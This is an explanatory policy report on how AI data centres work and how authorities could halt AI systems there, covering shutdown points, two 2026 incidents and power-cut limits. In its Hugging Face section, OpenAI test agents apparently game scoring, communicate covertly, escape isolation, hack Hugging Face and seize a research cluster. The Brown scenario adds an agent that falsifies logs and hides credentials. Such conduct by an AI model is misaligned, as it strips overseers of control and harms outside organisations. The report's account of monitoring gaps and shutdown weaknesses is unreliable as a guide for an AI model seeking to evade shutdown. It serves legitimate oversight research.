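# Regulating AI data centres for emergency shutdown, physical security and cybersecurity

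## AI data centres and who controls them

An AI data centre is an industrial site that mainly runs large numbers of AI chips, which are processors built or sold mainly for artificial intelligence calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. Companies use these sites to train AI models and to run them. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Running the finished model, called inference, lets it answer questions, write code or operate other software. Both training and inference use processing capacity, called compute. The largest sites now draw as much electricity as a city.

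Governments are considering whether officials should be able to order the shutdown of an AI data centre or a model running in it, and how well these sites must withstand thieves, saboteurs and hackers. The answers depend a good deal on how the sites work and which company controls each part of them.

### From the chip to the grid

The smallest working unit in a data centre is the server, a computer without a screen or keyboard. In an AI data centre, each server combines several AI chips with ordinary processors, memory and storage. One common model, Nvidia's DGX H100, has eight AI chips. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, describes how servers fit into the rest of the data centre. Technicians mount them in racks, where each server gets power and a network connection to its neighbours. Fast links between racks join thousands of chips into a cluster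 that can work on one calculation. Training a large model depends on those links because the chips must keep exchanging results as they share the work.

The chips give off a great deal of heat, which air or water carries out of the server room to chillers or cooling towers. Cooling uses 10 to 30 per cent of the site's electricity. Power comes in at high voltage, usually from the grid and sometimes from gas turbines on the site, and a substation steps it down. If the supply fails, batteries power the site for a few minutes and then diesel generators start. A data centre may therefore keep running after a utility disconnects it, though how much keeps running depends on the generators. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute measures data centres from public evidence, notes that backup capacity at the largest AI sites increasingly falls well short of peak demand.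 Fibre-optic cables connect the site to the internet.

Take a site that can draw 100 megawatts (MW) in all, about as much as 80,000 to 100,000 American homes. Some of that power goes to cooling and other building services, some to networking and storage, and the rest to the AI servers. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.2 times the power of its computing equipment if one of the largest cloud companies runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. It adds 14 per cent to the power of the AI servers for the other computing equipment. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The chip count follows by division:

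| Step | Efficient site (1.2) | Less efficient site (1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Computing equipment | 100 ÷ 1.2 = 83 MW | 100 ÷ 1.4 = 71 MW |
| AI servers | 83 ÷ 1.14 = 73 MW | 71 ÷ 1.14 = 63 MW |
| H100 chips, at 1.275 kW each | about 57,000 | about 49,000 |

Fifty thousand chips is a reasonable round estimate for a 100 MW site, though perhaps a low one. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as running 200,000 chips on 300 MW in March 2025, or about 67,000 per 100 MW. Newer chips also do more calculation per watt, so a 100 MW site built today would match the computing power of an even larger number of H100s. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, the site would cost about $3 billion, mostly for computing equipment.

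### Four kinds of company

A single site can involve four companies. The facility operator runs the building, including its power, cooling and physical access. The cloud provider rents out computing capacity in its own building or in leased space. The developer trains the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or in its own business.

Sometimes one company has several of these roles. Google owns data centres and chips, trains the Gemini models and sells products that run on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of the first Colossus site and its rival Anthropic as the user. Outside investors or the firm that built the data centre may also own a share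 of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Suppose a bank (the deployer) processes invoices with an AI system that uses a model over the internet. The bank can shut down its own software and cancel the passwords that let the software into the bank's accounts, but it cannot stop the model for anyone else. The developer can refuse requests from the bank or from everyone, but it has no control over the bank's software or over copies of the model's weights that other people hold.

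The cloud provider can suspend the developer's account or turn off the servers the developer rents, but it cannot easily pick out one model among everything the developer runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judge in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably tell training from inference, and measure how much compute a job uses, from billing records and basic technical data they already hold. To learn finer details, such as which data went into a training run, providers would need access to the customer's code and data. The facility operator has the least precise control. It can cut the power to a hall, but if it only houses other firms' servers it may not know what runs on them, and it cannot prevent a customer from moving the work to another site.

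An authority that wants something stopped at a data centre has to know whom to ask, and this information is often not public. Epoch AI, which studies AI data centres full time, reports that it sometimes cannot tell who uses one or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret.

### Six places to halt an AI agent

The invoice system in the example is an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can act as well as produce text. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, gives the most detailed account of where such a system can be stopped. It distinguishes the model from the program that carries out the model's requests. When a model is asked to send an email, it only produces a request, and a separate program that holds the password to the email account sends the email. The model and the program usually run on different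 companies' servers, and halting one leaves the other working.

Perez identifies six points at which a halt is possible.

| Point | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Instructions already issued | Developer |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
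| The program's server | The program stops there | The model, for all its other users; the program may restart elsewhere | Deployer or cloud provider |
| The model's servers | The model stops answering | The program, with tool requests already sent | Developer |
| The AI chips | No access to processors | Chips already in use, since today's export controls cover buying them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
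| The power supply | The local equipment stops | Everything outside the site; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

None of the six interventions reverses what the agent has already done, such as sending emails or making payments. The list is also incomplete, as Perez notes. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared software store, which was a seventh place where someone could have intervened. The order in which to act is a separate problem that the table doesn't address.

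In the last column, Perez assigns the model's servers to the developer, but in practice the best-known developers rent their servers, so the cloud provider can also shut them down. That gives an authority a second company to turn to if the developer cannot or will not act. It also means a cloud provider could take a model offline for millions of users by mistake.

The law has so far concentrated on the upper rows. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that, as of early October 2026, none of those in force names the chips, the power supply or the servers running a deployed system as things to be halted.

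### Why regulators look at buildings

Large clusters of chips are few, expensive and hard to hide, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to see. Pilz and Heim estimate that the world had between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres of all kinds in 2023, but 86 sites held about 44 per cent of global AI compute in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December, Epoch AI put the share in its database at 46 per cent, with a margin of error from 30 to 79 per cent.

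Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A rule that binds these five American companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI compute, at least until builders go elsewhere.

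In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power was the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW for computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is twelve to fifteen times the 100-megawatt example. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, followed at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. This order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It also depends on the measure, as Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. The growth in size is clearer. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

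Sites of this size are easy to detect. Satellite images show the cooling units, the rows of generators and the substation, and in the United States the diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that anyone can look up. Satellite images can also be used to assess sites in other countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, based partly on satellite images of its cooling plant. However, Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips, and sites below 100 MW are much harder to find.

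Heim and colleagues also argue from precedent, comparing cloud providers to airlines and banks, which governments already require to check identities, keep records and refuse service. On this view, a regulator doesn't need to monitor every AI company directly, because nearly all of them must use a provider that can monitor them. The comparison is weaker where the provider and the developer are the same firm, so Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover a company's internal use of its own chips.

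### The limit: running a model takes few chips

Regulating data centres is a good way to control the training of AI models, but much less effective for controlling models that already exist. Epoch AI estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. Each training run would use tens of thousands of chips, roughly as many as a 100-megawatt site holds.

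Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than a large data centre contains. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory to hold them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so thirteen chips are enough, and two eight-chip servers would leave some memory to spare. Those two servers draw about 20 kilowatts. The 100-megawatt site could hold about 3,000 such copies, but a single copy could run in a back room that satellites would not identify.

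Inference still uses a lot of compute in total. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI estimates that inference took about half of its compute in 2025. Closing a few large sites would cripple a service of that size, but it would not stop someone from running a single copy of a model that had been stolen or that its developer had published. Some proposals try to address this by gathering chips into a limited number of monitored sites, but a small stock of chips elsewhere would be enough to run a model.

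Closing a large site would also stop work unrelated to the target. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced models. Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and a single site may serve many customers. The further down Perez's table an authority goes, the more uninvolved users it affects.

### Stopping, stealing and breaking

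Proposals for AI data centres pursue three aims that public debate often confuses: shutdown capability, physical security and cybersecurity. Shutdown capability is a tested technical means for the authorities to halt a model, a cluster or a whole facility. A shutdown order is a binding instruction to use that capability, and has little effect without it. Physical security and cybersecurity protect against theft and damage by outsiders. They keep intruders away from the chips, cables and substation, and out of the networks that give access to the model weights. Security planners often grade the protection of weights by the strength of the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states.

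A data centre can meet one of these aims and fail at the others. One with armed guards and excellent encryption may be unable to halt one customer's model without cutting off the rest, while one with a perfect off-switch may leave its model weights open to any competent hacker. The aims can also conflict, because attackers can try to use any switch that officials can operate remotely. Perez warns that a system which obeys anyone who asks plausibly "can be commandeered as easily as halted". He recommends authenticating every stop command by means that the AI agent cannot interfere with.

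A shutdown power depends heavily on security, because an order to a developer or cloud provider works only on the copies that company controls. Once someone has stolen the weights, two servers are enough to run them, and the authority no longer knows where they are running.

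## How AI systems were stopped in two incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 two emergencies tested some of the halting points in Perez's table, and in both the AI systems were stopped without closing a data centre. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two strongest models, and the company withdrew the models from everyone. In July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, removed a large group of AI agents from its servers without knowing that they came from OpenAI.

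### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

The trouble began that Thursday. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about the model. Amazon's researchers had got it to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. Officials also reportedly feared that users in China had gained access to it.

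Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 pm Eastern time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal order, which had legal force, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours later.

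The order was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

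According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export office tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The department's legal basis was a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

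That basis looks weak because the rule concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls that scope unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials factual grounds for concern.

The Harvard essay argues that using a model may not count as an export. Under the export rules, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States when it "releases" the technology or its source code to that person. Fable 5 users get answers but never see the weights or the code. Commerce's export office has also treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on Fable 5's answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation. However, the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary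 software, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The order barred only foreigners, but Anthropic had to withdraw the models from Americans too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French tourist in Boston and some of Anthropic's own employees were also foreign nationals.

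Anthropic obeyed but disputed the grounds. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's filters, and that the bypass had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic argued that no developer can make filters that are impossible to bypass, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

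The technical claims come from Anthropic, which was defending its own product. After two weeks of further work with the government and Amazon, the company reported that one of the Amazon tests had found flaws and also produced code to exploit one of them. It also said that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code.

Lutnick's letter gave no end date. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo was still asking, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), what criteria would apply to restoring access and who in the administration would decide. Anthropic and the administration settled the matter between themselves. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that also refuses more harmless coding requests.

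On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, which Lutnick confirmed in a letter seen by Axios (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow. In July the head of Commerce's export office told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

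In Perez's terms, this was a halt at the model, the first of the six points. Requiring data centres to have a shutdown capability would have made no difference, because the developer, Anthropic, could already switch the models off and did so the same evening. Turning off servers or power would probably have been worse, since it could also have shut down Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover.

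A rule that cloud providers must identify their customers would not have helped much either, because when people use Anthropic's own services, the cloud provider's customer is Anthropic. Checking users' nationality when they sign up might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, including the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect computer systems.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

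In July, the company that first stopped the agents had no control over the model they ran on. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Perez, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

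The agents were trying to get better test scores. OpenAI (2026) first reported that they had gone to Hugging Face for the test answers. METR and Redwood later concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the scoring worked.

The first attempt to stop the agents failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later emergency did not learn how serious this was. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared software store where they were leaving messages. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board,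 because the repair had closed the routes the security team knew about but left the agents running.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and spread through them the next day. Hugging Face's security staff, using their own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without yet knowing its source.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were active inside OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. That day, a security alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

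The last step, finding out who was responsible for the attack, was partly luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Besides halting the tests, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. For the most severe alerts, a new internal rule requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for staff.

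Most of this account comes from OpenAI. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their outside review left out the warning signs in May and the week in which the agents took over a cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's own technical report covers more, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets it as a record of several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

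Hugging Face intervened at the services an agent uses, the second of Perez's points of intervention. This removed one target but left the agents free to work on others, as one would expect from Perez's table. Only OpenAI could stop the agents, by ending the test runs and taking the model offline.

A power to shut down data centres would have been useless before 20 July, because nobody knew which company to order, let alone which building. It would have added little afterwards, because all the agents depended on models that OpenAI was running, and OpenAI could stop them all once it understood what was happening. Within days, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Secretary order such a halt. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that the government was "very unlikely"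 to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and the dates in this case support him.

Duties to isolate and monitor dangerous tests look more promising. Data-centre security mostly aims to keep intruders out, but here the danger came from software already inside. OpenAI has a system that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident. The company also found that the model was over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get.

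### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Because two cases cannot show what usually happens when an AI system does harm, Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that a non-profit maintains. The version Perez used, from May 2026, held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003 and was too early to include either case. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop the classification rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of those, which left 1,213.

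In 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. A stop had to interrupt the harm while it was happening, so an apology, a later repair or a withdrawal after the damage did not count. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, killing the car's driver, and the investigation came only afterwards. The other 241 incidents divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
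|---|---|---|
| A decision by a private organisation, such as the developer | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The first row includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. The second includes the US aviation authority's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. The fourth row is the closest to data centres and makes up under 3 per cent of all the incidents. Even that share overstates the role of data centres, because the category includes online platforms that only carried an AI system's output.

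Perez also classified what could have stopped each incident that was not stopped, and judged none impossible to stop. In 340 cases, someone had a means of stopping the incident but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the law or technology for it was missing.

Perez counts a gap as legal if the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. For example, critics documented the errors of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. A gap is technical if the technology to stop the system did not yet exist. For example, in 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child because it could not detect the danger in time, and no legal power would have changed that. Of the 632 gaps, 506 were legal and 126 were technical.

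The balance reverses for agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with little human supervision.

| Kind of system | Legal gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A regulator has time to order a biased scoring program out of use, but a car that fails to detect a lorry needs a device that brakes within about a second. Perez finds the same reversal when sorting the gaps by harm. Where the harm was physical, 51 gaps were technical and 13 were legal.

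This supports only limited conclusions. Of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Perez found only two incidents in the set in which a system resisted being stopped. In one of them, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. OpenAI's problem in July was also different, because it had the authority and the means to stop its agents but did not know what they were doing.

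The classification is fairly rough. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed on whether the AI was central to the harm in 91 per cent of incidents, on what stopped it in 80 per cent, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But Perez also reviewed 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five. The labels for each system's degree of autonomy were even less reliable.

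The finding that 80 per cent of incidents had no stop is fairly robust. Perez counted the doubtful cases against the article's thesis, and counting them the other way would raise the figure to 86 per cent.

The finding that most gaps are legal is less certain. Perez's rules automatically count deepfakes and similar AI-generated material spread through platforms as legal gaps, on the view that victims mainly lack a right to have it removed. When Perez reversed the 78 cases in which this rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80 per cent to between 68 and 77 per cent. But both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases, and if all of those counted as technical, the legal share would fall to 41 per cent. Few people would reclassify every one, but the test shows how much the result depends on the choice to class deepfakes as legal gaps. The reversal for agentic systems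 does not depend on that choice.

The database also includes only reported incidents. The typical entry is recent, and public harms such as deepfakes are more likely to be reported than less visible failures. When a system is successfully stopped early, there is often nothing to report, so the 80 per cent figure is probably too high for harmful AI systems in general. If OpenAI had ended its tests in May, when its staff first saw agents on the internet, the episode might never have reached a public database.

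## Shutting down a facility and cutting its electricity

In both emergencies of 2026 the developer could stop its own models once it decided to, so nobody had to close a building. Officials would have to close one if the developer could not or would not act and they knew which site the model was running on. Closing a site is physically simple. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI system at the level of one data centre "could be trivially easy", because someone can pull a plug or block internet access. It is much harder to do this quickly and lawfully while preserving evidence and avoiding disruption to the site's other customers. Cutting the electricity from outside is a poor way to meet most of these requirements.

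### How operators bring a site down

Technicians routinely shut down servers for repairs. They first set the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, to stop sending new jobs to the affected servers. Running jobs then finish or save their progress. The technicians shut down the operating systems, switch off the servers and leave the cooling on until the equipment no longer needs it.

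With a harmful AI agent this order is dangerous, because the agent can keep attacking other computers, or copy itself elsewhere, while its jobs wind down. An emergency sequence should therefore cut the agent's connections early and the power late:

1. The cloud provider refuses new jobs from the account, so that the agent cannot start more copies.
2. The provider or the facility operator isolates the servers from the internet and from the rest of the site, except for a separate line that staff use for maintenance.
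3. The companies that issued the agent's passwords and access keys cancel them. Isolation does not achieve this, since a copy running elsewhere could use the same keys.
4. Staff pause the running jobs without clearing the servers' memory.
5. They copy the memory and the logs to storage that the agent has never been able to reach.
6. They switch off the servers, and then the cooling.

Different companies may have to take the first three steps, ideally at the same moment. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are experimenting with layers of this kind, which detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agent or shut off the resources it needs.

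Saving the evidence can take only a few minutes. A trillion-weight model fits on two servers with eight H100 chips each, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Copying all of that memory at 10 gigabytes a second would take just over two minutes. A model in training takes up more space because the training software stores several extra numbers for every weight, typically bringing the total to about 14 bytes per weight. For a trillion weights, that is 14,000 gigabytes, which would take 140 seconds to save if the cluster's storage accepts 100 gigabytes a second. An orderly shutdown of a whole site would probably take hours, because staff have to warn customers and shut down hundreds or thousands of racks.

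A quick way to cut power to the servers is to open the breakers between them and their batteries. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that does this. Within seconds, the servers lose everything in memory, including log entries not yet written to disk. Logs already on disk survive. Investigators may need the lost data to learn which keys the agent held and where it sent copies of itself. Repairs can also destroy evidence, as happened in July when OpenAI rebuilt its shared software store.

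An abrupt cut also harms people who have nothing to do with the agent. If another customer is training a model on 50,000 chips and saves its progress every half-hour, it loses up to 25,000 chip-hours of work. The cut could also interrupt a hospital's access to its records or a bank's payments. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) also warns about abrupt shutdowns, because power grids, finance and other critical systems depend closely on one another.

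Disconnecting the site from the grid is different again, because backup power takes over. The estimates below are rough.

| | Orderly shutdown | Opening the site's breakers | Disconnecting the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent stops | Minutes for isolation, hours for the whole site | Seconds | Minutes without backup power, days or longer with it |
| Evidence | Staff can save memory and logs | Memory is lost, most stored logs survive | Memory survives while backup power lasts |
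| Unrelated users | Staff can leave them running or give them time to move | Everyone on the same circuits loses service | Users without backup power lose service first |
| Who must act | Cloud provider and facility operator | Facility operator | Utility or grid operator |

Isolating the network is nearly as fast as cutting the power and loses much less. It fails if staff overlook a connection, as they could easily do with the maintenance line, so they still need the breakers as a backup.

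### The Brown University ladder

The fullest study of shutting down AI by cutting its electricity is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab dated 28 October 2026. It examines whether US authorities could do this to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. It uses RAND's definition of loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. This definition excludes ordinary breakdowns and deliberate misuse, in which authorities can order an owner to act.

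They arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Each rung is less precise and more costly than the one before.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
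| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Facility operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force companies to cut the network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, the site's landlord | Many companies must act, one missed link is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
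| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues see early signs of failure on the first two rungs. Agents under test may be able to evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used accounts their operators did not know about.

Cutting grid power becomes relevant when all the earlier safeguards have failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four reasons this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The AI agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. These could all happen together, because a capable system could cause them by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it.

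That argument is in tension with another part of the paper, where Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can set themselves up on other computers faster than anyone can detect them and issue an order. The case for cutting the power therefore depends on an agent that is clever enough to defeat five kinds of response but has not managed to copy itself out of the building. If no such agent is likely, the sixth rung has little use.

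Their main scenario avoids this difficulty because the early responses fail mostly for commercial reasons. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model for private use and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses several companies' servers. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its servers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

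Nothing in this scenario requires superhuman ability, and the hardware is in a colocation facility with a known operator. The scenario is a better argument for ordering the operator to cut the power than for ordering the utility to do it, because the operator can cut off one customer's racks without affecting the other tenants. The operator might well hesitate, since the customer pays its bills, its records look clean and wrongly cutting it off could lead to a lawsuit. The deployer has also been deceived, and could stop the agent itself if someone persuaded it that its logs were false. The main difficulty in such a case is getting proof in time.

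Colgan and colleagues similarly think that if the firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with the grid as "at best a weak backstop". American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes within a day, if the applicant shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. However, the agent keeps working while someone gathers evidence and brings a recognised legal claim.

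Their central finding is that if the United States concluded tomorrow that it had to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly. They describe five reasons an order could fail today, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. A deployed model is especially hard to find because, as Colgan and colleagues note, far more sites could run it than could have trained it.

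Colgan and colleagues accept that legal obstacles might quickly disappear in a civilisational emergency, and they deliberately study a smaller one. They criticise current proposals for settling who may decide to stop a system but neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

### How long a site runs without the grid

Suppose the utility disconnects the 100-megawatt site from the earlier example while every server is busy. The batteries take over at once. If they can carry the full load for five minutes, they hold 100 MW × 5/60 hours, or about 8.3 megawatt-hours. The diesel generators normally start within a minute, well before the batteries run out.

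A large generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of diesel, so the site burns 25,000 litres an hour at full load. A 48-hour supply is 1.2 million litres. The example assumes that the site stores this much diesel and that its generators can power the whole site.

| Source | Assumption | How long the site keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries alone | 8.3 megawatt-hours | 5 minutes |
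| Diesel in the tanks | 1.2 million litres | 48 hours |
| Diesel with deliveries | One 30,000-litre tanker every 72 minutes | Until the deliveries stop or the generators fail |
| Gas turbines on the site | Enough turbines and a working pipeline | Until someone stops the gas or a turbine fails |

A growing number of the largest AI sites lack enough backup power for their full load, so losing the grid would stop much of the work there within minutes. Disconnection is therefore fairly effective against a big training run, but less so against a deployed model, because each copy needs little power. The site can hold about 3,000 copies of the trillion-weight model, so each needs about 33 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. A one-megawatt generator could keep thirty copies running. One copy would use about 8 litres of diesel an hour, and the tanks that last the whole site two days would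 last that copy more than sixteen years. In practice, large generators run badly at such low loads and diesel spoils, but turning off 99 per cent of a site might still leave the agent running.

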